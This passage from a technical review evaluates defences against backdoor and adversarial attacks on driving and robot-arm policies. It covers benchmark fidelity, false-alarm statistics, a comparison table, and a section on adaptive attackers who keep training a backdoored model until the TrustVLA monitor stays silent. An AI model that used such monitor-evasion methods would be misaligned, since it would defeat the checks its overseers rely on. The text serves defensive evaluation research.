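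NAVSIM scores agree fairly well with closed-loop results. Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between NAVSIM and Bench2Drive scores across eight planners. One exception was SafeDrive, a cautious planner that came third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive. They attribute the drop to Bench2Drive's penalties for slow driving, but they also say that the scoring protocol they used reports slowness separately, so the cause is uncertain. The choice of protocol also matters, since the same planner scored 66 under one and 74 under the other. A tester should use one protocol throughout and report speed alongside the driving score.

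Newer benchmarks rebuild real streets as three-dimensional scenes and render what the cameras would record along the path the tested car takes. *Lao Siji* (2026) tests a driving policy on three of them, AlpaSim, HUGSIM and Odyssey. Their images are more realistic than CARLA's, but the other cars in the AlpaSim and Odyssey tests repeat their recorded movements and don't react to the car being tested.

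None of these benchmarks appears to include triggers. A tester could easily add an object to a CARLA route, and could script two cars to overtake at once, much as Chen and colleagues did in MetaDrive. Closed-loop testing might change the measured strength of an attack. *BadDreamer* reports that its backdoor is less reliable when the yellow rider appears in only some of the input frames, and on a road a rider comes into view gradually.

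A simulator can also hide a defence's delay. Sahu and colleagues ran CARLA in a mode that waits for the driving agent's answer before moving the traffic. In that mode, the car would travel no distance during TrustVLA's search for a trigger, which probably takes about 0.4 seconds.

### AD²: attacks in closed loop, a detector on recordings

Sahu and colleagues studied attacks on driving agents whose training nobody had tampered with, so none of the attacks is a backdoor. One uses sound to disturb the camera's stabiliser and blur the image, another uses electromagnetic interference to add coloured stripes, and a third alters the digital image so that object detectors find things that aren't there.

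The experiment used two agents, Transfuser and Interfuser, on one 1,130-metre route with heavy traffic. Blurring every frame cut Transfuser's driving score from 100 to 0.1. Blurring one frame in eleven, about twice a second, caused the two collisions in the worked example.

Interfuser has a safety controller that makes it more cautious. Without an attack, it scored 74 because it made needless stops and ran out of time. With mild interference in every fourth frame, it scored 100. The interference can hardly have improved its driving, so the difference is probably due to chance. Each score appears to come from a single run, and a defence that lowered the score by 26 points would be indistinguishable from variation of that size.

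The detector compares overlapping views from three cameras and two successive moments. It classified all 4,450 test samples correctly and took 0.16 milliseconds per sample. But Sahu and colleagues trained it on labelled examples of the same three attacks, whereas a defender rarely has examples of a backdoor's trigger. They also tested it only on recorded images and never let it control a car. They leave switching to a backup controller after an alarm to future work, so the closed-loop results cover only the attacks, not the detector's effect on driving.

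### What zero false alarms can hide

TrustVLA raised no false alarms in 2,000 clean episodes. If the true chance of a false alarm is $p$ per episode, the chance of seeing none in $n$ episodes is $(1-p)^n$. That chance falls below 5% only when

$$p > 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a defence raises no false alarms in 2,000 episodes, the test is compatible with any true rate from zero to about 0.15% ($3/n$). In a fleet making 500,000 trips a week, a rate of 0.15% would mean 750 false alarms a week. Ruling out more than one a week would take about 1.5 million trips without a false alarm.

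A car trip is also much longer than a robot's task. Suppose a robot episode contains 300 decisions and a 20-minute drive, at ten decisions a second, contains 12,000. If every decision carries the same risk, the upper limit becomes about 6% of trips, or 29,000 trips a week.

The AD² detector made no errors on 1,780 clean samples, which is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 0.17% per sample. At 20 samples a second, that could mean a false alarm about every 30 seconds.

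The most informative clean runs contain harmless things that look like triggers. Fu and colleagues added a plain white or grey patch to the image in 40 runs, and TrustVLA flagged none of them. This is encouraging, but 40 runs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 7%.

Real attacks would be much rarer than false alarms. If one trip in a million meets a trigger, the fleet would have one triggered trip every two weeks and up to 1,500 false alarms in the same period. Operators who check the alarms by hand would soon expect every one to be false.

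The harm from a false alarm depends on what the defence does next. Erasing a harmless poster may change nothing, but braking hard is more dangerous. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h brakes at 8 m/s² for no reason, and the driver one second behind, travelling at the same speed, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. The second car hits the first at about 38 km/h.

NAVSIM would probably not count that crash, because it counts only collisions that are the tested car's fault. A benchmark with reactive traffic could also miss it if the simulated drivers react faster than people do. Testers should therefore count hard braking without a hazard as a separate result.

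### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

A defence published in a paper is available to attackers too. An attacker who supplies the model can run the defence on it before release and keep training until the alarm stays silent. Fu and colleagues simulated this by having the attacker minimise

$$L_{\text{attack}} + \lambda\, \lVert \psi(x_{\text{trigger}}) - \psi(x_{\text{clean}}) \rVert^2$$

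The first term makes the trigger work. In the second, $\psi$ stands for the internal measurements that TrustVLA monitors, and $\lambda$ sets how hard the attacker tries to make triggered images look normal. To succeed, the attacker must keep the anomaly score low, ensure that removing any small region of the image changes that score little, preserve ordinary performance and still make the robot fail. Fu and colleagues argue that these aims conflict.

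TrustVLA caught all 100 triggered runs, but by the same calculation as before, it could still miss up to 3% of such runs. In the clean runs, the robot succeeded 98 times out of 100 without the defence and 93 times with it. TrustVLA raised no alarms in the clean runs and so changed no images, which means the difference is probably due to chance. However, a real drop of that size caused by the defence would have produced the same success rates.

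Other defences did worse against an informed attacker. STRIP became no better than guessing at detecting triggers in a world model, and a trigger resembling an ordinary Breakout screen defeated projection. Bending the lanes on the map is designed to defeat the off-road check. Certified voting doesn't need to be tested against an informed attacker, because its proof covers every attacker who changes no more than a certain number of drives.

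Sahu and colleagues tested their detector only against attackers who don't know about it. They argue that evading it would take very precise sound or radio signals, which interference on a real road would disturb. That argument doesn't apply to backdoors, because someone who plants a backdoor can adapt to the detector during training, where there is no interference.

### The defences side by side

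The table gives one main result for each defence, before and after applying it. A dash means there appears to be no published result. "Closed loop" includes games and robot arms.

| Defence | System tested | No trigger | Trigger present | Driving | Closed loop | Adaptive attacker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hiding 75% of road users | Trajectory predictor | Error up about 0.1 m | Backdoor weak at 10% poisoning, strong at 30% | Prediction only | No | — |
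| Clipped gradients and noise | Trajectory predictor (HiVT) | Correct forecasts 95.3% → 93.3% | Attack success 91.1% → 88.5% | Prediction only | No | — |
| Smoothed actions | Policies in MetaDrive | — | Failures 100% → 21–31% (braking); 100% → 100% (left turn) | Yes | Yes | — |
| Learning with safety constraints | Policies in MetaDrive | Reward 388 → 290 | Failures still 65–73% | Yes | Yes | — |
| COPA, plain vote | Highway simulator | Reward 28.9 → 29.1 | Proof only: 7.2 changes tolerated on average | Yes | Yes | Covered by proof |
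| CausalVAD | Planner on Bench2Drive | Success 14.2% → 19.4% | — | Yes | Yes | — |
| CBD | Traffic-sign classifier | Accuracy 96.3% → 95.2% | Attack success 99.7% → 1.8% | No | No | Held in one test |
| Spectrum as second input | Image classifier (CIFAR-10) | Accuracy 87.3% → 84.7% | Attack success 92.5% → 3.1% | No | No | Partly held |
| CADET masking | SparseDrive on nuScenes | Path error 0.89 → 0.96 m | — | Yes | No | — |
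| TrustVLA | Simulated robot arm, BadVLA | Success 97% → 97% | Success 0% → 90% | No | Yes | Held in a small test |
| Bera | Real robot arm (OpenVLA) | Success 82.5% → 80.0% | Attack success 93.3% → 5.0% | No | Yes | — |
| Projection | Breakout | Score 445 → 212 | Score 33 → 221 | No | Yes | Failed |
| BehaviorGuard | Breakout | Score 445 → 465 | Score 33 → 518 | No | Yes | — |
| Fine-tuning a world model | Simulated robot arm (Reacher) | Success 78% → 81% | Success 10.6% → 8% | No | Yes | — |
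| Plan2Cleanse | Humanoid race | — | Wins 35% → 53% | No | Yes | — |

Learning with safety constraints is the only defence in the table that was tested in closed loop on a driving policy with a planted trigger and also had its effect on ordinary driving measured. It did badly both with and without the trigger. Smoothing looks more promising against sudden braking, but the table has no figure for its effect on ordinary driving. Getting one would take little work, because Chen and colleagues have already trained the smoothed policies. Someone would only need to drive them on ordinary routes, including some where the car has to make an emergency stop.
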